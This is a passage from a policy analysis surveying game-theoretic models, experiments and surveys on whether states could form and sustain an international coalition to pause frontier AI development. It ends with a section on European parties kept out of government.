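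A member with foresight considers how the others would respond if it left. In a coalition of eight, each member nets 1.4. A member that left would at first get 2.1, because the other seven would still be exercising restraint. But they would then be tempted to leave too, and the coalition would shrink to four, which is stable. The first to leave would end up with 1.2, less than the 1.4 it gets by staying, so each member stays. Foresight therefore makes eight a stable size as well as four, and the coalition of eight secures 16 of the possible 20 units.

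This stops working if someone takes the leaver's place. If one of the two outsiders joined to save the coalition, it would have eight members again, and the leaver would get 2.4 without contributing. It also works only if members expect the others to leave fairly soon after them. A government that hopes to build a decisive AI system within months may not care that the agreement would unravel over several years.

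### How coalitions grow

Two papers from 2026 study coalitions as they form. In Grabisch and colleagues' model, countries join or leave one at a time until none wants to move, and they avoid any path that would leave them worse off than acting alone. The researchers found that the process can end in a larger coalition if leaving has a cost. In the ten-actor example, an exit fee of more than 0.7 would keep a coalition of all ten together. But it wouldn't persuade a fifth actor to join the first four, and might well deter it. A departing state could also refuse to pay unless the others already held its deposit.

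Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, asks separately whether countries would ever reach a universal agreement and whether it would last. In this model, blocs of countries can sign wider agreements with each other, and if an inner agreement ends, every agreement built on it ends too. Heitzig proves that a universal agreement, once reached, lasts. Barrett's result is more pessimistic because it assumes that a country can leave and benefit as the others carry on, whereas in Heitzig's model a country can only cancel the agreement for everyone.

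Reaching the agreement is harder. Heitzig shows that countries are certain to reach it if there are three of them, if they care little about the future, or if what they could gain by haggling over shares is small compared with each one's share of the overall gain. In other cases they might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever, though whether this can happen is an open question. Patience can make agreement harder to reach, because a patient country loses little by waiting for better terms. A new agreement divides the gains relative to the situation when it is signed, so a country in a weak position at that time has a reason to hold out. China might therefore refuse a pause while American laboratories are ahead, and the United States might be reluctant if China took the lead. The model also assumes unlimited side payments. Without them, a universal agreement would still last, but much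 of the argument that countries would reach it would fail.

### Clubs led by great powers

In the models that Carraro and Siniscalco review, when countries can sign rival agreements, they usually form more than one coalition and never one that includes every country. For example, fifteen identical countries might split into groups of nine and six.

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023) applies similar ideas to the United States and China. In the model, an established power sets up a club, then a rising power sets up another, and smaller countries join one or neither. They prefer a club close to their own political outlook and led by a power they already depend on. Because members share the costs, each wave of new members lowers everyone's share and can attract another wave. A superpower may therefore move its club away from its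 own preferences to win more members.

In Kikuchi and Liu's model, an outsider gets nothing from a club it hasn't joined, so it cannot free-ride. This assumption fits a club that offers something useful, such as data centres or chips, better than it fits a pause. Kikuchi and Liu also assume that neither superpower can join the other's club. Their model can help explain how rival AI blocs might form, but this second assumption rules out a coalition containing both the United States and China.

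In a simpler calculation by Nordhaus, the United States and China form a pair. Without penalties, countries that differ only in size form stable pairs, the largest with the second largest and so on down the list, because partners of similar size gain about equally from each other's efforts. Nordhaus suggests that their 2014 climate agreement may have been such a pair. The two countries are much less equal in AI compute than this calculation requires, though their AI models are more evenly matched.

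### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

In all these examples, an outsider enjoys the protection that the members provide. An outsider whose own AI system could cause a global catastrophe would have no such protection. Suppose that each of the ten actors gains 3 if all ten restrain themselves, and nothing if even one doesn't. Each still nets 2 under full restraint, but an actor that stays out now gets 0 instead of 2.7, so it can't free ride.

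Some of the remedies work better when nine members have no reason to continue without the tenth. A rule that the treaty needs all ten is then believable, and each member knows that leaving would end the agreement. Barrett notes that in coordination games, where each country wants to do what the others do, good outcomes can last without outside enforcement. But all ten could also continue without restraint, since no country gains by starting alone.

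However, success now depends on the actor that values safety least. Suppose one of the ten thinks the danger is exaggerated and values its removal at 0.5 instead of 3. It won't give up 1 for that, so the other nine lose a total of 18. They could change its mind with a payment of slightly more than 0.5, but any of them could also threaten to wreck the agreement and demand a share of the 18, even if it would have restrained itself without being paid. Penalties also become harder to use, because a club that brings in only nine of the ten achieves nothing.

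The real danger probably lies between this case and the earlier ones. Suppose that each unrestrained actor has the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, ten unrestrained actors create a total risk of nearly 10%, and each one that stops removes about one percentage point. In that case, a partial coalition is well worth having, and free riding is the main problem. If the chance is 90%, nine actors that stop reduce the risk only from almost 100% to 90%, and the remaining risk comes entirely from the tenth. Governments will therefore disagree about whether a coalition without the United States or China is worth forming if they disagree about how dangerous one unrestrained developer would be.

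## Models of an AI pause that a rival may refuse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. In this model, teams that think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster have little reason for restraint. If all teams are this hostile, skill and corner-cutting matter equally, and nobody knows how capable any team is, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

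### Two states that race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats a disaster as much worse than defeat. Two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it is slower but safe. One of the two still wins, so a "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a permanent halt.

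The result depends on four variables. The capability gap is the leader's advantage in areas such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage runs from 0, when a state loses nothing if its rival wins safely, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Technical uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. More of it makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

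Each state has two thresholds for the harm from losing control. It would pause above the lower threshold if its rival also paused, and above the higher one even if its rival raced. Comparing the two states' thresholds gives four possible situations: both race, both pause, each pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

### A numerical case

In one case worked out from the model's equations, the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), and the two states are level. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time, but each win carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing against a paused rival is still better than a mutual pause if the cost of losing control is below about 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory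 is above it.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival wins more often. A state would do this only if the cost of catastrophe were above about 8.9. If the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.

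Now suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enough to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | The two states are level | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
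| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

In this model, the gap makes a mutual pause easier at some costs and impossible at others. At a cost of 5, level rivals would have to trust each other to pause, but a clear leader pauses anyway and the laggard then follows. At a cost of 2, level rivals could agree to pause, but a laggard refuses because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better by pausing alone, which lowers the risk of catastrophe to just under 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

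*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that laggards may be more cautious than this. In that model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

More uncertainty makes a pause easier. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for level rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then helps less. Keeping uncertainty at 0.1 and reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

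In a bleaker model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The numerical case suggests a possible reason, since a state facing a rival determined to race lowers the risk by less than three percentage points when it pauses. If pausing did not lower the risk at all, the size of the catastrophe would not affect the state's choice.

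Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence is mostly American and British, so it provides little information about how China's leaders see the danger. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

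### When progress is hidden

The states in that model choose only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. The pattern is similar. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and at high risk permanent racing is no longer stable. But if capability is already far beyond what is safe, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would lose too much profit and carry too much risk in the meantime.

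Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. Until then it can race unseen, and it can keep the lead it gains even after its rival responds. At intermediate risk, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay between developing and releasing a model is short enough. An outside evaluator placed in each firm could help by revealing progress earlier. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to the United States and China.

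### How long a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time states would have to respond to hidden progress. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that diffuses from the leader. This diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

If the leader halts, the follower soon has less to learn from it and must rely more on its own, slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simpler version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, the catch-up time is about twice the original lag. Without diffusion,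 it equals the lag.

Gan, however, assumes the 12 months, taking the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculating the diffusion rate that would produce it. The resulting estimate that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion is therefore not independent evidence for the 12 months.

Gan defines the response window as the time a country has to respond to a secret advance. In the model, the window shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply, because computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up with the halted leader. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The visible gap between the two countries would stay the same.

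### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret programme within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With a 32% chance of detection within that window, the average payoff from cheating is 2.5, the same as from pausing.

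As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance of finding the programme, which costs more. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with a payoff of 1.64, which is better than racing. By month 24 the cost is 1.80 and the payoff only 0.70, so both countries would rather race. Pausing and racing are equally good at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

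| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Gan tests Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years, which would extend well past any of these dates.

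Even when monitoring is enough to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would require about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. Each country would lose 5.2 from this, but gains only 1.5 from cooperating. An agreement with only enough monitoring to deter cheating would protect its members against a calculating rival, but not against one that values winning more than they realise.

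The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the main example, a race between both countries carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but elsewhere in the paper it is 80% in Gan's simulations. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart the race, and the follower would know this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat would become believable after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. Greater danger makes a pause more valuable, but it can also leave the members without a believable response to cheating.

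The window is shorter when rivals are more alike. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then start at the standard monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost.

The figure of 18.9 months may be too generous for the United States and China. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which would put China at about 38% of the leader's speed. In Gan's two nearest cases, with speeds of 27% and 42%, cooperation lasts until months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. Cooperation might last longer if China uses a much smaller share of its compute for frontier research than the United States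 does.

### How one country's slowdown can raise global risk

If both countries develop AI at full speed, the global risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80%. If the leader adopts a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk from its own AI reaches a ceiling, the leader's risk, calculated without the follower, falls from 75% to 65%. But global risk rises to 97% if the follower keeps racing.

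The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end, when its systems are most capable and the monthly risk is highest. This gives the follower time to build similar systems. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast. Two dangerous programmes therefore run at the same time for longer, and the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. A rule that made the leader's researchers use older AI models would have a similar but smaller effect, raising global risk to 87%.

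Slowing down early works much better. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, reduces global risk to 29% even if the follower keeps racing, because the leader builds up safety knowledge before its most dangerous systems exist. The leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken.

These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by stopping it. If both programmes instead run to completion, global risk is 99% with or without the ceiling, and 94% with the leader's pause. A domestic slowdown would then do no extra harm, but even a well-timed one would achieve little unless the follower joined.

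### What would bring in a reluctant leader

Before a pause can start, a leader that expects to win must be willing to give up the race. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, consider when it would. These guarantees are secure processors on AI chips that could prove how the chips had been used, or block forbidden uses. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an equal agreement is worth 1, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state joins if

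value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it stays out of the pause. If it thought the risk was 20%, it would expect 0.96 and join. If the risk were above one-third, even a state certain to win would join. Aarne and Petrie print a different formula for this threshold, which would give two-thirds, but the condition above gives one-third.

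The laggard could also offer concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader, such as letting it keep part of its lead. The laggard expects only 0.27 from racing, so it can concede a lot and still do better than by racing. But a laggard that concedes too much may later be tempted to cheat, especially if the pause has shortened the time it needs to catch up.

This model probably makes agreement look a little too easy. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth more than 0, racing is more attractive than the formula implies, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

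The leader can also make concessions to the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. This pact can be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether the pact prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

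Monitoring helps sustain an agreement, but without one, information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model by allowing a less capable state to win by luck. When states learn how capable their rivals are, those that are far apart in capability compete less and can be more careful, while closely matched states cut back on safety because a small gain in speed could decide the race.

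Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Public information about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does when luck matters a lot, but secrecy is safer in a highly decisive race between hostile states. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6. Decisiveness is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' uncertainty, so the numerical case above, with an uncertainty of 0.1, has a decisiveness of 10. Revealing that the two states were level might make such a race more dangerous.

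Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because each race also had other causes.

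American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, so greater openness before an agreement could intensify the race, but once both sides have agreed to pause, it would help them catch cheating. This is a reason to introduce inspections together with limits on development, rather than publish detailed capability comparisons first and hope that restraint follows.

An outsider's attitude to risk also affects other states. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that cares less about disaster takes fewer precautions, and its rival then does the same. If the work of the state that loses the race can also cause a disaster, both states invest less in safety, because each can free-ride on the other's precautions.

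### When a refusal is fatal

A leader's refusal does more damage than a laggard's in these models. In the numerical case with a gap of 0.2, the leader would pause alone if the harm from losing control exceeded about 1.4, but the laggard would do so only if it exceeded 16.4. A laggard that pauses has little chance of winning, and its restraint does little to reduce the risk from a leader that is racing. In Gan's model, the leader can still usefully pause for up to 12 months if the laggard refuses. To pause longer, it needs the laggard's cooperation or must accept being overtaken.

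The exact dates and thresholds deserve little confidence. Gan writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and strategic control. If the leader expected to keep 60% of the control after a contested race instead of 50%, the last workable month would fall from 18.9 to 2.9. The finding that the response window shrinks during a pause is more reliable, because it depends only on compute growing and a follower being able to use it.

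The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party trying to keep the presidency may favour policies against the country's long-term interest. A pause of several years would have to survive at least one presidential election, and companies on both sides would have reasons to lobby against it.

A two-player model has no coalition for a third country to join and no group of members to share the cost of monitoring. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a pause harder to sustain. One possible reason, based on Gan's model, is that if the United States and China both paused, a third country could race openly, and inspections of the two members would not slow it down. The United States and China could safely pause only until that country caught up, unless they persuaded it to join or cut off its chip supply.

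## Experiments on joining, refusing and expelling

The treaty and pause models assume that an actor accepts any agreement that leaves it better off. In laboratory experiments, people playing for real money often reject such agreements if someone else would benefit without contributing.

### Refusing to carry an outsider

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Amsterdam in which 164 people played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player got 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot gave each of the four players 0.4 points, so the contributor lost 0.6 points while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

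Some groups could first form an organisation whose members all had to contribute their full 20 points. Players said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then learned how many others were willing and voted on whether to form it, and a single no vote blocked it. Outsiders were still free to contribute nothing.

If three players go ahead and the fourth contributes nothing, each member ends the round with 23.3 points, after sharing the organisation's small running cost, and the outsider has 44. If nobody contributes, everyone has 20, so a player who cared only about points would vote yes. But when three players were willing, they went ahead only 23% of the time. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69% of the time overall and 94% in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 had all four players, although standard theory favours an organisation of three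 here.

In a second version, each point paid 0.65 to everyone. Groups with three willing players then went ahead 37% of the time, and groups with four did so 91% of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal payoffs. That would also explain why players refused less often in the second version, where refusing cost them more.

The 23% figure understates how willing each person was to form the organisation, because any of the three could block it. If each voted yes 61% of the time, independently of the others, all three would agree only 23% of the time. Some may also have voted no to push the outsider into joining in a later round. Organisations of four became more common over the 20 rounds while smaller ones did not, which fits either motive.

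Whatever the motive, a threat to abandon a partial agreement seems more believable than the treaty models suggest. This strengthens the case for a minimum participation rule, which deters free riding only if the willing members would abandon the agreement when too few join. But it also means governments might reject a pact without the United States or China even if it would make them safer. In the second version, players whose attempt to organise had failed contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option to organise. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that failed negotiations can do harm.

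### Letting members set the terms

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) found in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that more players join a coalition when its members decide how much to commit. In the experiment, which they first described in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), 500 students in Magdeburg played ten rounds in groups of ten. Larger contributions cost a player disproportionately more, so a selfish player would contribute 5 points, while the group would earn the most if everyone contributed 50. The last column of the table shows how far each group's earnings rose from the selfish result towards the best possible one.

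| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution of all ten | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 | 21% |
| Members must do what is best for them jointly | 3.5 | 12.1 | 24% |
| Members must do half as much | 3.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Members' lowest proposal binds them all | 5.1 | 14.8 | 29% |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten players | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 | 47% |

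The strict rule attracted about three members, as the theory predicted. The theory predicted six for the half-strength rule, but it attracted no more than the strict one and left the group worse off than having no coalition. This result suggests that weakening a treaty to bring in reluctant states, as diplomats often do, may fail to attract them.

Under the third rule, players saw how many had joined, and then each member proposed a minimum contribution. About five joined, perhaps because they knew they could propose a low minimum if too many others stayed out. But the larger a coalition was, the further its binding minimum fell below what would have been best for its members. A strict minimum made players less likely to join in the next round. An AI agreement negotiated by its members may therefore attract more states than one that a single power drafts and offers for signature, but its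 terms may be weaker.

The Magdeburg students accepted partial coalitions that players in Amsterdam would probably have voted down. Under the first two coalition rules, the students could not refuse, because they committed themselves before they knew how many others would join. States can usually wait to see who else ratifies, which makes them more like the Amsterdam players. They cannot use the most successful rule in the table, because nobody can compel a state to take part.

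### Voting members out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups remove members. They put 128 Brown University students into groups of 16 and gave each student 10 experimental dollars in each of 15 rounds. Every dollar in the common pot paid 0.2 dollars to each member. After every round except the last, members could vote to expel anyone, and the votes of half the group were enough. An expelled player moved permanently to a second group, which had its own pot but gave each player only 5 dollars a round and held no votes.

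Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the players' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions in the original group started at 83% and approached 98% by round 12, while the group expelled an average of 4.5 of its 16 members. Other students played the expulsion game twice and expelled fewer people, 2.25 on average the first time and 1.25 the second. Many low contributors gave more after votes that fell short of expelling them, and each such vote raised the player's next contribution by roughly 0.4 dollars.

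The expelled players earned little. Each dollar contributed paid 0.2 dollars to every member, so contributing raised a group's total earnings only if it had at least six members, and the expelled players' group was never that large. Most of them soon contributed nothing and earned 5 dollars a round, whereas twelve full contributors in the original group would earn 24 each. Even so, average earnings across all players, including the expelled, were higher than without expulsion. Part of the penalty was that the experimenters halved the money of anyone expelled, so a milder exclusion might have deterred fewer people.

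Expulsion also cost the remaining members the money that the expelled players had been contributing, which averaged just over 6 of their 10 dollars in the round that led to their expulsion. A coalition that expels a state for partial compliance would similarly lose whatever restraint that state had been exercising.

Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that members who relied on the threat of expulsion never learned to trust one another. In a follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote others out only once, after round 5. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before it. Both results suggest that the threat of a vote raises contributions mainly before the vote takes place.

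Expulsion worked here because it cut the expelled player off from the benefit. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that it can't work that way for public goods such as clean air or national defence. A state expelled from an AI pause would still benefit from the members' restraint and would no longer have to restrain itself, so it might welcome expulsion. The threat of expulsion would be much stronger in a club that shares chips, data centres or research. Unlike the expelled students, though, a state with its own frontier laboratories could hurt the group it had left.

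### Avoiding a catastrophe

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to prevent a shared loss. Each group of six students had €40 per person and ten rounds in which to put €120 into a joint account. If the group fell short, its members faced a known probability of losing whatever they had left. Half of the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

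Groups did better in Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, where 400 students could make non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding announcements of what they would contribute. Each group of ten had to buy 150 chips or every member would lose €15. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. An equal share was 15 chips, costing €6. If the other nine bought their shares, a player who bought none would save €6 but lose more than €15, so contributing was worthwhile as long as the others did. Eight of the ten groups facing this fixed loss reached the target. Another ten groups faced a random loss between €10 and €20, and all of them reached it.

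When the number of chips needed was instead a random figure between 100 and 200, all 20 groups failed. They proposed about 166 chips on average, rather than 150, but bought only about 80. Roughly four-fifths of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

The incentives explain this. When the threshold was uncertain, buying one more €1 chip lowered the chance of losing €15 by at most one percentage point. That made the chip worth at most €0.20 to its buyer, including the €0.05 that every chip paid, but up to €2 to the group. Each player therefore did better by leaving the purchase to someone else.

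AI resembles the uncertain version, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. If the result carries over, governments might announce ambitious limits and then exceed them. Research that estimated this capability level more precisely could then help an agreement more than research on how bad the harm would be.

That conclusion depends on governments already agreeing that the harm would be serious. Even the smallest loss in the experiment, €10, was large enough to make contributing worthwhile. Milinski's groups mostly failed when the loss was less likely, and a government that thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely is in a similar position.

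A single uncooperative player can also cause failure. Both groups that failed when the loss was known to be €15 failed because one member contributed far less than promised. Communication may not help with such players. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, it helped cooperative players persist when their group fell behind but did not influence genuine free riders.

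### Whether the public cares who else joins

Survey experiments test whether voters share the players' reluctance to act while others stay out. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, showed hypothetical treaties to people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The treaties varied in cost, participation and enforcement, and support was higher when more countries took part. In the United States, changes to the terms raised support from 29% to 47%.

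People can prefer a broad treaty to a narrow one and still want their own country to go ahead if others refuse. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked citizens of the United States and 25 other countries about acting only if other countries do, and found little enthusiasm for it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals that favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Making safety the goal raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while making the rules international raised it by only about three. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.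 The Chinese and American governments, which matter most for a pause, are therefore under little public pressure to make it international. The survey did not vary which countries would take part, so it can't show whether Chinese participation would increase American support.

American polls come closer to that question, but they present China as a rival rather than a possible partner. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters chose stricter rules over keeping the lead. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be important to the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

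RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of Americans, asked about U.S. leadership in AI on its own, rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. A poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Voters might accept an American pause without China, but these answers don't show how they would react if a Chinese company took the lead during one.

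### From students to states

The students earned about €24 in Amsterdam, about $25 at Brown and about €11 in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment. Such small sums are less of a problem for comparing rules, since groups under different rules played for similar amounts, than for predicting how often a government would reject an unfair agreement. A student who refused an organisation of three gave up about 3 points, whereas a government might give up protection from a catastrophe. The lower refusal rate in the second Amsterdam version suggests that governments would tolerate more unfairness if they thought the danger was great.

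However, the outsider in the Amsterdam experiment gained only money, while a state that stays out of an AI pause could gain power over those that joined. Governments would then have a reason to refuse a pause that left some states out, even if they cared nothing about fairness. The players were also equals, whereas the United States has most of the world's compute. Dannenberg and colleagues warn that differences in wealth, costs and benefits may make it harder for countries to agree on a common minimum.

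We also can't learn much about secret cheating from these experiments. In the main versions of the joining experiments, a player who joined had to contribute the required amount, and at Brown all players could see each other's contributions. In a pause, inspectors would have to do the enforcing and disclosing that the software did in these experiments.

Students also decide for themselves, while negotiators answer to people at home. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play a game much like the one from 2008. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer ones to make up most of the shortfall. This can still prevent the catastrophe if the others are able to compensate. In an AI pause, the others often couldn't compensate through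 extra restraint.

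## How European parties have been kept out of government

European parties have kept rivals out of government for decades, through many elections and changes of leader, while the groups in those experiments played for only an hour or two. Most of the parties excluded today are on the far right, and the parties that exclude them usually say that they threaten democracy or the rights of minorities. However, the largest party to stay out for a long time was Communist.

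| Excluded party | National vote near the start | Vote at the end, or latest | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Communists | 18.9% (1946) | 26.6% (1987) | Out until the party dissolved in 1991 |
| Vlaams Blok, later Vlaams Belang (Belgium) | 1.9% (1987) | 13.8% (2024) | Out, except in a few towns |
| National Front, later National Rally (France) | 9.6% (1986) | 33%, with allies (2024) | Out of national government |
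| Freedom Party (Austria), first exclusion | 9.7% (1986) | 26.9% (1999) | Entered government in 2000 |
| Freedom Party, second exclusion | 16.2% (2019) | 28.8% (2024) | Came first but stayed out |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 10.1% (2012) | 16.7% (2025) | In government 2024–25, then out again |
| Sweden Democrats | 5.7% (2010) | 17.6% (2026) | Supported a government from 2022, without ministries |
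| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 4.7% (2013) | 20.8% (2025) | Won its first state premiership |

### Italy's Communists

The Communists had ministers in Italy's first governments after the fall of Mussolini. In May 1947, as the Cold War set in, the Christian Democratic prime minister Alcide De Gasperi formed a cabinet without them. The neo-fascists were also unacceptable as partners, so no majority could form without the Christian Democrats, who sat in every cabinet for more than four decades. This gave them the same kind of veto that party A gained in the hypothetical parliament when the others barred P.

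Maintaining the veto required larger concessions from the Christian Democrats as they lost votes and needed more partners. They brought in the Socialists in 1963, and by 1983 the Socialist leader, Bettino Craxi, could claim the premiership with 11.4% of the vote, because the Christian Democrats had no other acceptable way to form a majority.

The Italian Communists had some influence without office. In 1976 they won 34.4%, only about four points less than the Christian Democrats, and Giulio Andreotti formed a minority government that survived because they abstained. In 1978 they voted for his next government but still got no ministries. By the time they withdrew their support early in 1979, their supporters had seen them share the blame for austerity, and they lost four points at the election that followed.

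The exclusion ended only after the party dissolved itself in 1991 and most of its members founded a social democratic party. That successor won 21% of the vote in 1996 and joined a lasting government that year.

### Belgium and France

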